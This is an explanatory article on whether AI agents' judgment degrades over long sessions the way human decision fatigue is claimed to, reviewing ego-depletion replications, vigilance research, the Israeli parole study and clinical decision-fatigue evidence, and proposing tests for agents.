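# Do AI agents' judgments degrade over long tasks the way tired people's are said to?

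## What fatigue means, and how to test for it in a person or a model

Decision fatigue is the claim that making many decisions in a row worsens the later ones or pushes them toward easy defaults. Researchers have applied it to parole hearings, prescriptions and financial forecasts. Users now report a similar problem with AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose an action, see the result and choose again. They say an agent that began a session well makes more mistakes some hours in. If judgment declines on a schedule, in people or in software, supervisors might do well to check the work on that schedule.

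*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) compares nurses whose shifts overlapped at 1177 direct, a Swedish telephone service for medical advice. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, on a five-level scale. During the overlap, a morning nurse might have been working for six and a half hours and an afternoon nurse for about half an hour. Morning nurses had handled 25.6 calls on average, and afternoon nurses 4.2. Callers reached the nurses in a more or less random order, so both groups heard the same mix of complaints.

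A coding agent several hours into repairing a program may reopen files it has already read, repeat a command that failed earlier, and write summaries that add nothing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes these habits, citing tests of software agents over long conversations. A fresh comparison is easy to set up, since anyone can start a second copy of the same agent and give it only the request.

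The obvious explanation in both cases is that the worker is tired. For the nurse, that could mean several different things.

### Four kinds of human fatigue

*Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* notes that research on fatigue has no standard taxonomy. This makes it easy to apply a result about one kind of fatigue to another.

The most familiar kind of fatigue is the feeling of tiredness. *Fatigue and Human Performance* treats this feeling, along with the growing aversion to carrying on, as separate from any drop in performance, and experiments show that people can feel more tired without performing worse. Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, had 50 people watch a grid of 15 gauges for ten blocks of nine minutes and click whenever a gauge hit its limit. Fatigue ratings rose and pupils shrank, which suggests that people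 were making less effort, yet neither response times nor missed signals got significantly worse with time. The task may have been too simple to show a loss, or practice may have offset it. *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* found that the feeling depends on more than elapsed time. It grew with the effort people had just exerted, but rest trials of the same length did not raise it.

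Sleep loss differs from task fatigue and has its own time course. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) reviews evidence that it slows reactions and causes lapses of attention. People limited to four or six hours of sleep a night report more sleepiness at first, then their ratings level off while their performance keeps falling. Recovery takes several nights, so a short break won't reverse the effects. *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate sleepiness from task fatigue. Waking 27 people after about two hours of sleep mainly raised drowsiness and mind wandering, with smaller effects on performance. In a second study, with 40 participants, harder tasks raised reported fatigue and hurt performance. However, the fatigue score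 included ratings of how demanding the task was, and those ratings account for part of the rise.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a person keeps watching for them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces its study to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In the laboratory, Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe in *The vigilance decrement*. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

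Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher may become worse at telling signals from noise (a loss of sensitivity) or may demand more evidence before reporting anything (a shift in criterion). Klein and Feltmate point out that a watcher may also stop looking for a while. All three produce more misses, so researchers cannot tell them apart by counting misses.

Decision fatigue usually shows up as a drift toward the easy choice. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, give the example of German car buyers configuring an Audi, who became more likely to accept the default options after a run of complex choices. The review traces the idea to ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. Andersson and colleagues make a similar prediction without assuming a limited resource. They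 argue that long mental effort becomes unpleasant, so the decision-maker gathers less information and relies more on prior expectations. A tired nurse, for example, would give a caller with chest pain whatever rating she usually gives callers with chest pain.

### What an agent carries through a session

Because of how an agent works, none of this transfers directly to a language model. In one task that Mittal (2026) gave nine models in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the agent must follow a hidden chain of nodes to a target. Inspecting each node reveals the next, so the agent cannot plan the route in advance. Each inspection is a step, meaning one operation the agent must get right.

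Software around the model runs the loop. In each round, it gives the model a text containing the instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier outputs and the results of its actions so far. The model writes the next action, the software carries it out and appends the result, and the next round begins with a longer text. The context window is the text the model can use to produce its next output. It has a maximum size, and once the history exceeds that size, the software has to drop or summarise part of the history.

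The model itself consists of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. Any fatigue-like decline during a session must therefore come from the context, the notes the agent has saved, or the surrounding software, including files the agent has altered. Starting a fresh context removes the accumulated text but does not fix a misleading note or a half-broken program.

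If someone copies the full text of a six-hour session to another machine and continues it there with the same model, the new copy should perform just as the original would, apart from the randomness in how models pick words, even though it has done no work. A nurse's tiredness after an afternoon's work can't be transferred to a colleague in this way.

Some researchers use the word for models anyway. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define "cognitive fatigue" as a progressive decline, within a single run, in how well a model follows its instructions, how stable its internal state is and how well calibrated its predictions are. They combine three measurements, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into an index for every word-piece the model produces:

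FI = 0.40 × (loss of attention to the prompt) + 0.35 × (abnormal certainty or uncertainty about the next word-piece) + 0.25 × (drift of the internal state from where it started)

In a language model, attention sets how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. The attention weights sum to one, so more text tends to leave a smaller share for the original prompt. When Marwah and colleagues padded the input with neutral filler and left the question and evidence unchanged, attention to the prompt, a component of their index, collapsed earlier. The index is useful because it closely tracks repetition and falling accuracy in the small models they studied, which had 1 to 13 billion parameters. But time spent resting did not raise fatigue in people, whereas filler that gave the model no task was enough to change this component, so "long input" describes the change at least as well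 as "tired" does.

### Five signatures to look for

A better approach is to ask what fatigue does to behaviour and then look for the same effects in agents.

A fatigued person or model should make more errors as a task goes on, even though the difficulty stays the same. *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* (Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard design, in which people do one long, effortful task while the experimenter tracks their performance. The equivalent for a model is a long session of equally hard problems, where fatigue would show up as more wrong answers among the last fifty than the first fifty. The problems need to be independent, because if the model is keeping a running balance, one early mistake makes every later balance wrong even if it does each later sum correctly.

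Rest should restore performance that fatigue has lowered. In *The Effects of Time on Task in Response Selection*, people worked through three blocks of about an hour, and their felt fatigue fell almost to its starting level after each short break. Recovery can be slower. In *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, people still felt more tired than at the start 20 minutes after finishing 32 minutes of demanding work. For an agent, rest could mean a pause or a reset. A pause changes nothing, because the model receives the same text after an hour's wait as it would have received at once. A reset starts the agent again with a fresh context, which replaces nearly all the text the model receives, so recovery after a reset fits a cluttered context as well as it fits fatigue.

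A third sign of fatigue is a drift toward default choices or low effort. Andersson and colleagues measured the drift toward defaults by finding the urgency rating each nurse gave most often for each type of complaint, then testing whether tired nurses chose it more often. The same measure would work on a model that sorts applications or reviews code. To measure low effort, one could count how many files an agent opens before it settles on an answer, or how often it stops early. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of agents on realistic tasks, suggests that some failures come from models ending a task before they have explored what was available. This is evidence of fatigue only if it becomes more common as a session goes on.

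The decline should also carry over to unrelated tasks. Mangin and colleagues also describe the design for testing this, in which one group does a demanding first task, another does an undemanding one, and both then do the same second task. Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, gave 18 people two hours of Sudoku and tested them at intervals on a different task, spotting the missing digit in a rapid series. The participants got worse at the digit task but not at a simple reaction-time task, so even in people the carry-over has limits. For an agent, the test is to interrupt a long debugging session with an unrelated question and compare the answer with one from a fresh context. The test also needs a control in which the same question follows an equally long text that involved no work. If the answers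 after the session and after the text are equally bad, length explains the loss.

Finally, if tired people are partly less able and partly less willing, incentives should partly reverse the decline. In *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*, Massar, Csathó and Van der Linden (2018) describe agreement that both are probably at work. The experiments on money conflict. When Pütz and colleagues offered a €5 bonus in the last two blocks of their gauge task, people responded faster, missed less and even reported less fatigue. Gergelyfi and colleagues varied the reward throughout and found that more money did not offset the effects of fatigue. Varying the reward throughout is more informative on this point, because offering a bonus only at the end cannot show whether it would have helped fresh people just as much.

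The same problem arises when testing a model. Telling it late in the session that the task is important may improve the output, but so might telling it at the start. The message may also help just by repeating the instructions close to where the model is writing. A fair test would try the message both early and late, and compare it with a neutral reminder of the task.

Some of these signatures are better than others for telling fatigue from other causes. A model that handles long inputs badly would make more errors late in a session, recover after a reset and do worse on unrelated questions, without anything like tiredness. If a model increasingly preferred easy options, or responded to incentives only late in the session, that would be harder to explain by input length alone.

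### Why failing at longer tasks is not enough

Many reports that agents wear out are based on the fact that they succeed less often on longer tasks. But longer tasks also offer more chances to fail. If one wrong step fails the whole task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right throughout will finish about 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks. Likewise, a nurse who has taken 25 calls is more likely to have misjudged at least one than a nurse who has taken four, even if neither is tired.

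Evidence of fatigue has to show that individual steps get worse as a run goes on. Mittal reports such a fall, with average accuracy per step dropping from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. That is closer to what we would expect from fatigue, but many steps depend on earlier ones, so some of the drop may be the effect of earlier mistakes. Comparing different tasks is also difficult, because long tasks may be harder in other ways. *The Tool Decathlon* sorted its tasks into three groups by the average number of turns, or exchanges with the model, that agents took on them. Success was generally lower on tasks that took more turns, but two leading models did better on the longest group than on the middle one.

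### Terms for weighing the evidence

Studies of human fatigue report their results in a few standard terms, including effect size, which measures how large a difference is. The most common effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls effect sizes the most important outcome of empirical studies. Andersson and colleagues designed their test to detect a d of 0.20, which they equate with a shift of ten percentage points in a choice people make 40% of the time.

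A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* give it as p(D | H₁) / p(D | H₀), where D is the data, H₁ might be that tired nurses choose differently, and H₀ that they do not. A value of 10 supports an effect as strongly as a value of 1/10 supports its absence, so a study can produce positive evidence that there is no effect.

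A Registered Report is a study whose hypotheses and analysis a journal accepts before the results are known. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. The format matters for decision fatigue because the idea can be made to fit almost any pattern after the fact. If tired nurses make shorter calls, this could be explained as gathering less information, while longer calls could be explained as needing more time to take the information in. Because either result could pass for fatigue, Andersson and colleagues kept call length out of their main test.

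## Laboratory experiments on tired people

Most laboratory evidence for decision fatigue comes from research on ego depletion. In the standard experiment, some people do a task that takes a lot of self-control and others do one that takes little. Everyone then does the same second task, which also takes self-control. If the people who had the harder first task do worse on the second, ego depletion theory holds that this is because they used up some of a limited resource.

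*Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) introduced the theory with four experiments. In the best known, people who had to eat radishes and leave chocolates alone then gave up on unsolvable puzzles after 8.35 minutes on average, according to Baumeister's lecture slides. People who ate the chocolates kept going for 18.90 minutes, and people who skipped the food stage for 20.86. Because the last two groups were so close, resisting the chocolates seemed to explain why the first group gave up sooner. In another experiment, people who had suppressed their emotions did worse on anagrams afterwards.

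### Choosing and sugar

In one of the 1998 experiments, people who made a meaningful personal choice about how to act also gave up sooner on a later task. In 2008, members of the same research group generalized this, claiming that choosing and self-control use the same resource. They reported that people who had made a series of choices had less physical stamina afterwards and procrastinated more.

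The experiments on choosing link ego depletion to decision fatigue. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht considers the two the same idea and traces the term "decision fatigue" to the journalist John Tierney, who later wrote a book with Baumeister. But the experiments mostly measured people's self-control after they had made choices, while decision fatigue also requires that their later decisions get worse.

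*The Strength Model of Self-Control* (2007) compares self-control to a muscle and describes blood glucose as an important component of its energy. If that were literally true, mental effort should lower blood sugar and a sweet drink should restore self-control. But the paper also notes that motivation can temporarily block the effects of depletion, which should not be possible if a person has run out of fuel. In 2012 Daniel Molden and colleagues reported that self-control also improved when people rinsed their mouths with a sugar solution without swallowing it, which suggests that the taste of sugar worked as a signal of reward.

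Baumeister and Vohs (2016) gave up the simple idea that the brain runs out of fuel. In their revised theory, people who have used some of their energy hold back the rest. The revised theory fits the evidence on motivation better, but it is harder to refute because it allows a tired person to suddenly perform well given a good enough reason, which the original theory ruled out.

### Correcting for unpublished results

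In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 83 studies containing 198 tests. The average effect was d = 0.62, which would be noticeable in daily life. If scores follow a bell curve, the average depleted person would do worse than about 73% of people in the comparison group.

The average effect in published studies can be too large if researchers and journals mostly leave out results that show no effect. Small studies inflate it most. With 20 people in each group, the observed difference has to reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant. If only significant results are published, small studies will report large effects even if the true effect is small.

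Evan Carter and Michael McCullough looked for this pattern in Hagger's data. One of their methods, the precision-effect test, fits a line through the results:

d = b₀ + b₁ × SE

SE is a study's standard error, which is larger for smaller studies. A positive b₁ means that smaller studies report bigger effects. The intercept, b₀, estimates what a study would find if it were so large that its standard error was zero. *Cognitive Reserve?* recounts that with this correction the depletion effect disappeared and even turned slightly negative. In a second analysis, which used stricter criteria and included unpublished work, Carter and colleagues found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that the effect on every other kind of task was indistinguishable from zero.

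Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, argues that chance cannot explain hundreds of positive findings, because it would have produced just as many results showing that people do better when depleted. This would be a good argument if all results were equally likely to be published. But a researcher who expects depletion and finds the opposite may well conclude that the experiment went wrong and never write it up.

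The correction has a weakness too, because researchers might sensibly run small studies where they expect large effects, which would produce the same slope without any bias. *Is Ego Depletion Real?* (2018) reviewed the arguments on both sides and concluded that the existing evidence could not settle the matter. Settling it required new experiments whose results would be published whatever they were.

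### Three large replications

The first, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), was a Registered Report by Hagger and colleagues with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Participants first picked out letters in text, with a harder rule for the depletion group, and then identified the odd digit out of three while ignoring its position. The effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. That interval is compatible with no effect or a small one, but it is far below the published average of 0.62.

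Critics objected to the letter task. In the original version, people first spend some time crossing out every "e", then have to break that habit when the rule changes. Dang (2016) pointed out in a commentary that Hagger's replication skipped the step that forms the habit. Baumeister says he suggested several procedures that had worked for him, and that the organisers rejected them all because they wanted something quick that a computer could run. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* replied that people can always find fault with a method once they know the result, and doubted that the critics would have questioned the task if it had produced the effect.

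Kathleen Vohs, one of the theory's leading proponents, then led a replication, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). Experts on depletion proposed tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well they expected each to work. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people using one of two procedures.

In 20 of the laboratories, people crossed out every "e" on a page for seven minutes, which built the habit that Dang had found missing. For the next eight minutes, the depletion group had to take the neighbouring vowels into account, while the others carried on as before. Everyone then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen, not knowing that two of them were impossible. They rang a bell when they wanted to stop. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion group had to avoid any word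 containing an "a" or an "n". Everyone then answered questions that call for a reasoned guess, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

The combined effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, finding that the data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of around 0.30, a value they chose as roughly midway between the 2010 and 2016 estimates. This is moderate evidence against an effect of that size, but much weaker evidence against one of 0.08.

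The figure-tracing task allows a rough comparison with the radish experiment, which also measured how long people persisted at impossible puzzles. In 1998 the radish group stopped more than ten minutes sooner than the chocolate group. In 2021 the depletion group stopped 27 seconds sooner than the control group, after an average of about 16 and a half minutes (d = 0.15). That gap is a small fraction of the original one, though the 20-minute limit may have hidden some of the difference, because many people kept working until close to the limit.

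Defenders of the theory prefer the study's result for all participants, a statistically significant effect of d = 0.08. The main analysis left out 30% of them under rules set in advance, mostly for making too many mistakes in the letter task, not being native speakers or using their phones. Baumeister counts the study as half a success and complains that an editor made the researchers put the full-sample result in a supplement. But Vohs and colleagues had chosen the exclusion rules to make sure that the first task had its intended effect. If depletion were real and the rules worked, leaving those people out should have made the effect larger. The two estimates, 0.06 and 0.08, are also nearly the same, and the second was significant partly because the sample was larger.

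Englert and Bertrams (2021) concluded in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the study supports neither side. Their conclusion is too dismissive, because a study this large can show that an effect is small under the procedures experts thought most likely to reveal it.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), Dang, Barker and colleagues tried a different pair of tasks with 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. The depletion group named the colour in which each word appeared, and most of the words spelled a different colour, such as "BLUE" in red. For the comparison group, word and colour always matched. Both groups then had to identify a letter that appeared briefly on one side of the screen, just after a flash on the other side had drawn their eyes away. The depletion group made slightly more errors (d = 0.10, interval 0.01 to 0.19).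 An earlier single-laboratory study with the same tasks had found an effect nearly five times as large.

Dang and colleagues calculated that an experiment needs 1,571 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. Most published studies of depletion had far fewer. Two other tests also found no depletion. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) reported a preregistered experiment, and *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* used data from Many Labs 3, a large replication project.

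The three multi-laboratory results are compatible, since an effect between d = 0.01 and d = 0.14 would fit inside all three intervals. At d = 0.10, the average depleted person would do worse than about 54% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A difference that small could matter across millions of decisions, but it would not be noticeable in one person over an afternoon.

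### Were the tasks too short?

Defenders reply that the replications barely tired anyone. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), in which Baumeister and colleagues restate the theory, recommends longer and stronger tasks to ensure fatigue. Dang and colleagues had made a similar point after their 2021 study. Most depletion tasks last less than ten minutes, which may exhaust some people but only warm up others. Baumeister says the tasks are short because laboratories often pay participants by the half hour and so try to fit everything into one.

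The replications' measurements partly support this reply. In Vohs's study, the depletion group rated themselves only 0.24 standard deviations more tired than the comparison group, and in Dang's 2021 study the difference was 0.26. If depletion is a kind of fatigue, neither study produced much of it.

Vohs's data are evidence against the objection that the tasks were too easy, though not against the objection that they were too short. People found writing without the two forbidden letters much harder than writing freely (d = 3.09 on a scale combining difficulty and effort). Yet the two groups performed almost identically afterward (d = 0.01, interval from −0.10 to 0.12), so five minutes of intense effort was evidently not enough to impair later performance. The letter-crossing task felt only moderately harder than its easy version (d = 0.46) but was followed by a slightly larger loss in performance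 (d = 0.12, with an interval that just included zero).

Baumeister maintains that researchers rarely create a depleted state without seeing its effects. The writing task looks like one such case, unless depletion means something other than the result of hard effort. A defender could define it as feeling tired, and in an exploratory analysis Vohs and colleagues did find larger losses among people who reported more fatigue from the first task. But participants gave those ratings after the second task, and having just given up on a puzzle may make people more inclined to report being tired.

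The reply also creates a problem for the theory, because the original experiments were short too. The theory became famous for the claim that a few minutes of restraint weakens self-control on an unrelated task. If the effect requires half an hour of hard work, most of the studies behind the 2010 average of 0.62 should have found very little.

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, tested longer work directly. They used 30 to 40 minutes of a demanding version of the flash-and-letter task, followed by a task in which people respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples with 2,078 participants, in laboratories and online, they found effects of d = 0.31 to 0.35, meaning that the average person in the depletion group would do worse than about 63% of the comparison group. Results were similar across samples, and the data were more than 700 times more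 likely if there was an effect than if there was none.

This is the best evidence that sustained mental work can impair performance on a second task. It makes duration a plausible explanation for the earlier failures, but the tasks changed as well, so it does not isolate the effect of duration. The cleanest test would randomly assign people to different lengths of the same first task. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* tested the prediction that depletion grows the longer people work, using an online experiment with alternating blocks of tasks, and found no such increase. In *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (2019), Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski had people practise the colour-naming task for an hour and tested them on another task before and after. Dang and colleagues cite this as one of the studies in which longer work produced a medium to large effect. The before-and-after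 design accounts for people who were already worse at the second task.

Baumeister thinks the 2025 result should settle the debate in favour of ego depletion. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht accepts the result but thinks it shows only that long effort tires people, which researchers have known for over a century. Ego depletion added the idea of a special resource that a few minutes of self-control could drain, and a study of 40-minute tasks doesn't support that idea. Inzlicht, who notes that he has worked with Dang, argues that the many earlier findings based on brief tasks need retesting from the beginning.

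Inzlicht is right about the older studies, because evidence that a 40-minute method works cannot validate a five-minute one. He and Baumeister now largely agree on the result itself, though they still disagree about its cause. Baumeister calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue", and both expect longer and harder work to have larger effects.

### Watching for hours and working all day

Research on sustained attention started with long tasks. Baumeister says that one inspiration for ego depletion was that navy personnel failed to keep their attention on sonar screens, even when missing a submarine could kill them. In Mackworth's laboratory version of a radar operator's job, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps. They had to press a key when it occasionally made a double jump.

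People watching for signals detected fewer of them as time passed, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Most of the loss came between the first half hour and the second, and detection then changed relatively little. If watching steadily drained a resource, one might expect performance to keep falling. The plateau could mean that watchers settle into a level of attention they find bearable, although a resource that partly refills during the task would also fit.

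Psychologists have explained the decrement in two opposite ways. One view is that watching is hard work even when almost nothing happens, because the person must keep comparing each movement with a standard in memory. This predicts a steeper fall when the signals are harder to tell apart. The other view is that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders, which predicts a steeper fall when the task is more monotonous. Experiments give some support to both, and a slow, featureless display that demands fine distinctions would be both tiring and boring.

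The vigilance decrement is better established than ego depletion as first proposed, but it is narrower, since it concerns detecting rare signals in a long, uniform stream. Someone who makes 60 varied decisions in an afternoon has more to do, and each decision brings new information.

A 2022 study by Antonius Wiehler and colleagues came closer to a real working day. For more than six hours, one group did hard versions of memory and attention tasks while another did easy versions. At intervals, participants chose between a small reward that was quick or easy to get and a larger one that took more waiting or effort. As the day went on, the group doing the hard tasks shifted more towards the quick and easy rewards than the other group did. Decision fatigue predicts this kind of shift towards low effort, and time alone cannot explain the difference because both groups worked for equally long.

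The researchers also scanned participants' brains and found that glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal, had built up in part of the hard-work group's prefrontal cortex. They suggest that this build-up makes further mental control harder. This reverses the glucose theory, because the brain would have enough fuel but accumulate a substance it must clear away. However, a difference between groups cannot show that glutamate caused the choices. The study was also far smaller than the multi-laboratory projects, so both the shift in choices and its chemical explanation need replication.

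### What rest and rewards should do

The main theories disagree about whether tired people have run out of something or are unwilling to continue. A supervisor would need to let them rest in the first case, but a reward might work as well as rest in the second.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects an opportunity cost. People can attend to only a few things at once, so working on one task means giving up what they could achieve on others. As a task goes on, its benefits may shrink while the alternatives look better, which makes it feel harder. In a related theory by Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel, effort is itself unpleasant, and the unpleasantness builds up until people turn to something more rewarding. According to boredom theories, the problem is that the task is no longer interesting enough to hold attention.

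| Theory | Why performance falls | What rest does | What a reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent resource | The supply has run out | Restores performance as the supply refills | Nothing, once the supply is gone |
| Conserved resource | The person is holding back what remains | Restores performance | Restores performance at once, at the price of a larger drop later |
| Opportunity cost | Other uses of attention have become more attractive | Helps most if the person can do those other things | Restores performance, with no extra drop later |
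| Boredom | The task no longer holds attention | Helps less than a change of activity | Helps if it makes the task more engaging |

The evidence fits the spent-resource theory least well. Baumeister himself reports that depleted people could do well when offered a good incentive, and he abandoned the idea that the resource runs out for that reason. A telephone call was enough to restore Mackworth's watchers, which is also hard to explain if they had used up a resource. Boredom and opportunity cost explain it more easily, since a call offers novelty and a brief chance to do something else.

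The conserved-resource theory makes a more distinctive prediction, that tired people who do better for a reward will do worse afterward. Baumeister says his experiments showed this, with people "extra depleted" after making the extra effort. But that evidence comes from the same period as the small studies that failed to replicate, so it deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiments on a larger scale. Newer experiments have had mixed results even on whether rewards improve tired people's performance. A late bonus improved performance in Pütz's gauge-watching study, but Gergelyfi and colleagues found that higher rewards did not offset the effects of two hours of Sudoku.

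Asking people about their motivation has done little to show whether tired people do worse because they are less willing. If so, they should report less motivation for the second task. In Vohs's study, both groups reported almost exactly the same motivation, and a Bayes factor of about 34 favoured no difference. But the groups also performed almost the same, so there was hardly any drop in performance to explain. It would be worth asking about motivation again in an experiment with a longer first task.

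According to another theory, depletion mainly affects people who believe willpower is limited. In Dang's 2021 study, people who considered willpower unlimited slowed down less on the second task. That difference disappeared after the researchers removed participants who might have been guessing, and there was no such difference in error rates. Vohs and colleagues did not find the pattern the theory predicts.

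Adding a reward and a third task to Dang's 2025 design could separate the remaining theories. After 40 minutes of hard or easy work, half of each group would be offered a bonus for doing well on the second task. Everyone would then do a third task without a bonus. If the bonus closed the gap between the hard-work and easy-work groups on the second task but widened it on the third, people would seem to be conserving something. If the gap closed and stayed closed, a change in willingness would be enough to explain the worse performance after hard work.

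Laboratory evidence so far supports a modest form of fatigue. Half an hour or more of continuous, demanding work can make people worse at a second task, and a day of such work may make them more willing to take the easy option. The evidence that a few minutes of self-control worsens performance is much weaker, and any effect is probably too small to notice.

None of the four multi-laboratory projects tested decision fatigue itself. Their participants crossed out letters, avoided words, named colours and looked away from flashes. No project tired people by having them make choices, or measured whether they then relied more on defaults. The claim that making decisions weakens the ability to decide therefore rests on smaller experiments and on records of people who make decisions at work, such as the judges in a well-known study of parole hearings. But Andersson and colleagues found no evidence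 of decision fatigue in records of Swedish nurses.

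## Records of judges, doctors and nurses at work

Judges, doctors and nurses make many similar decisions in a row, and their employers record these decisions. Researchers can use the records to look for decision fatigue in people who are tired for ordinary reasons and whose choices matter. But nobody assigns cases to times of day at random, so the people seen at four o'clock may differ from those seen at nine.

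### The parole rulings

The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*. Eight experienced judges made the rulings on 50 days over ten months (Columbia Business School, *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*, 2011). Breaks for a snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

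Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that the judges were mentally depleted. Refusing parole leaves the prisoner where he is, so a tired judge might choose it as the easier option. The recovery after each break also fits fatigue, but the judges both ate and rested during breaks, and we cannot tell from the records which helped.

The drop in parole approvals from 65% to nearly zero is suspiciously large. In laboratory studies where people did 30 to 40 minutes of hard work, the effect was about d = 0.33, which would lower a 65% approval rate to about 50%. The effect of a shorter task, d = 0.10, would lower it to about 61%. A session of parole hearings would have to impair people far more than the hardest of those tasks did for fatigue alone to bring approvals close to zero.

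Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard raised a different objection in the same journal later in 2011. They wrote that the fatigue explanation "depends on the order of cases being random". According to Risely, a company blog that quotes their letter, they thought the order was not random because the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer tended to go last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one.

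If every session began with prisoners who had lawyers and ended with prisoners who did not, approvals would fall from 35% to 15% during the session and rise again after the break, even if the judges never tired. This would explain the pattern but only part of the drop, because the approval rate at the end of sessions was lower than even the 15% rate for prisoners without lawyers. Danziger and colleagues maintained in a published reply that their effect persisted.

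### How a tireless judge could produce the same pattern

Danziger and colleagues reported that the judges' favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones about 5.2. Glöckner (2023) simulated what would happen if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A session lasts 20 minutes. Half the cases end in release and take ten minutes each, while the other half end in refusal and take five. The cases come in random order. Before each one, the judge glances at the file. If the case won't fit into the time left, the judge takes the break early and hears that case first afterwards.

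The first two cases always fit, because even two releases take exactly 20 minutes. A third case can end in release only if the first two were both refusals. A fourth case can take place only after three refusals, when five minutes remain, so it has to be a refusal as well. Over 16 typical sessions, the results would look like this:

| Place in the session | Sessions that get this far | Releases | Release rate |
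|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Second | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Third | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In five of the 16 sessions, the judge stops early because the next case is a release, and that case opens the following session. In the other 11, the next case is equally likely to be a release or a denial. The release rate for the first case after a break is therefore (5 + 5.5) / 16, or about 66%. The close match to the real figure is a coincidence, but the rise after the break results from the judge stopping early before releases. The release rate drops to zero and recovers after the break, although the judge would have decided each case the same way at any hour.

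The example works only if the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take. A judge who simply heard whatever came next, and ran over time when necessary, would release half the prisoners at every point in the session. Real cases also vary more in length than those in the example, and favourable and unfavourable rulings differed by only about two minutes on average. Even so, Glöckner found that this little planning could produce much of the reported drop. Fatigue may still explain some of the rest, but the original graph doesn't show how much.

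Studies of other courts have had mixed results. Andersson and colleagues cite an unpublished study that found a weaker form of the same pattern, one later study that supports decision fatigue in court and two that do not. Ravi Shroff and Konstantinos Vamvourellis (2022) examined judges' decisions about pretrial release in a large American city. Release rates fell modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner but did not recover after the meal, as they should have if the judges had needed rest or food. There is also little research on judges. Only two of the 23 articles that Choudhury and Saravanan collected from several professions concern them.

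### Patients seen late in the day

Much more evidence comes from medicine. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) screened 14,740 records and found 82 relevant studies, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers had found a significant effect in 45% of the cases where they tested for decision fatigue statistically. These effects appeared in diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment.

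If decision fatigue did not exist and every test were sound, only about 5% of the results would be significant. Selective publication could raise that share, and so could a real difference between morning and afternoon patients. A study that failed to account for that difference would be more likely to find a significant effect the larger it was. Maier and colleagues also concluded that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately.

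Researchers have rarely measured the fatigue itself. *Clinical decision fatigue* (2025), another review, covers 25 empirical papers, only one of which measured decision fatigue directly. The others used stand-ins, such as how long a doctor had worked or how many patients she had seen. Andersson and colleagues describe time of day as a common stand-in, and the most recent large study still uses it.

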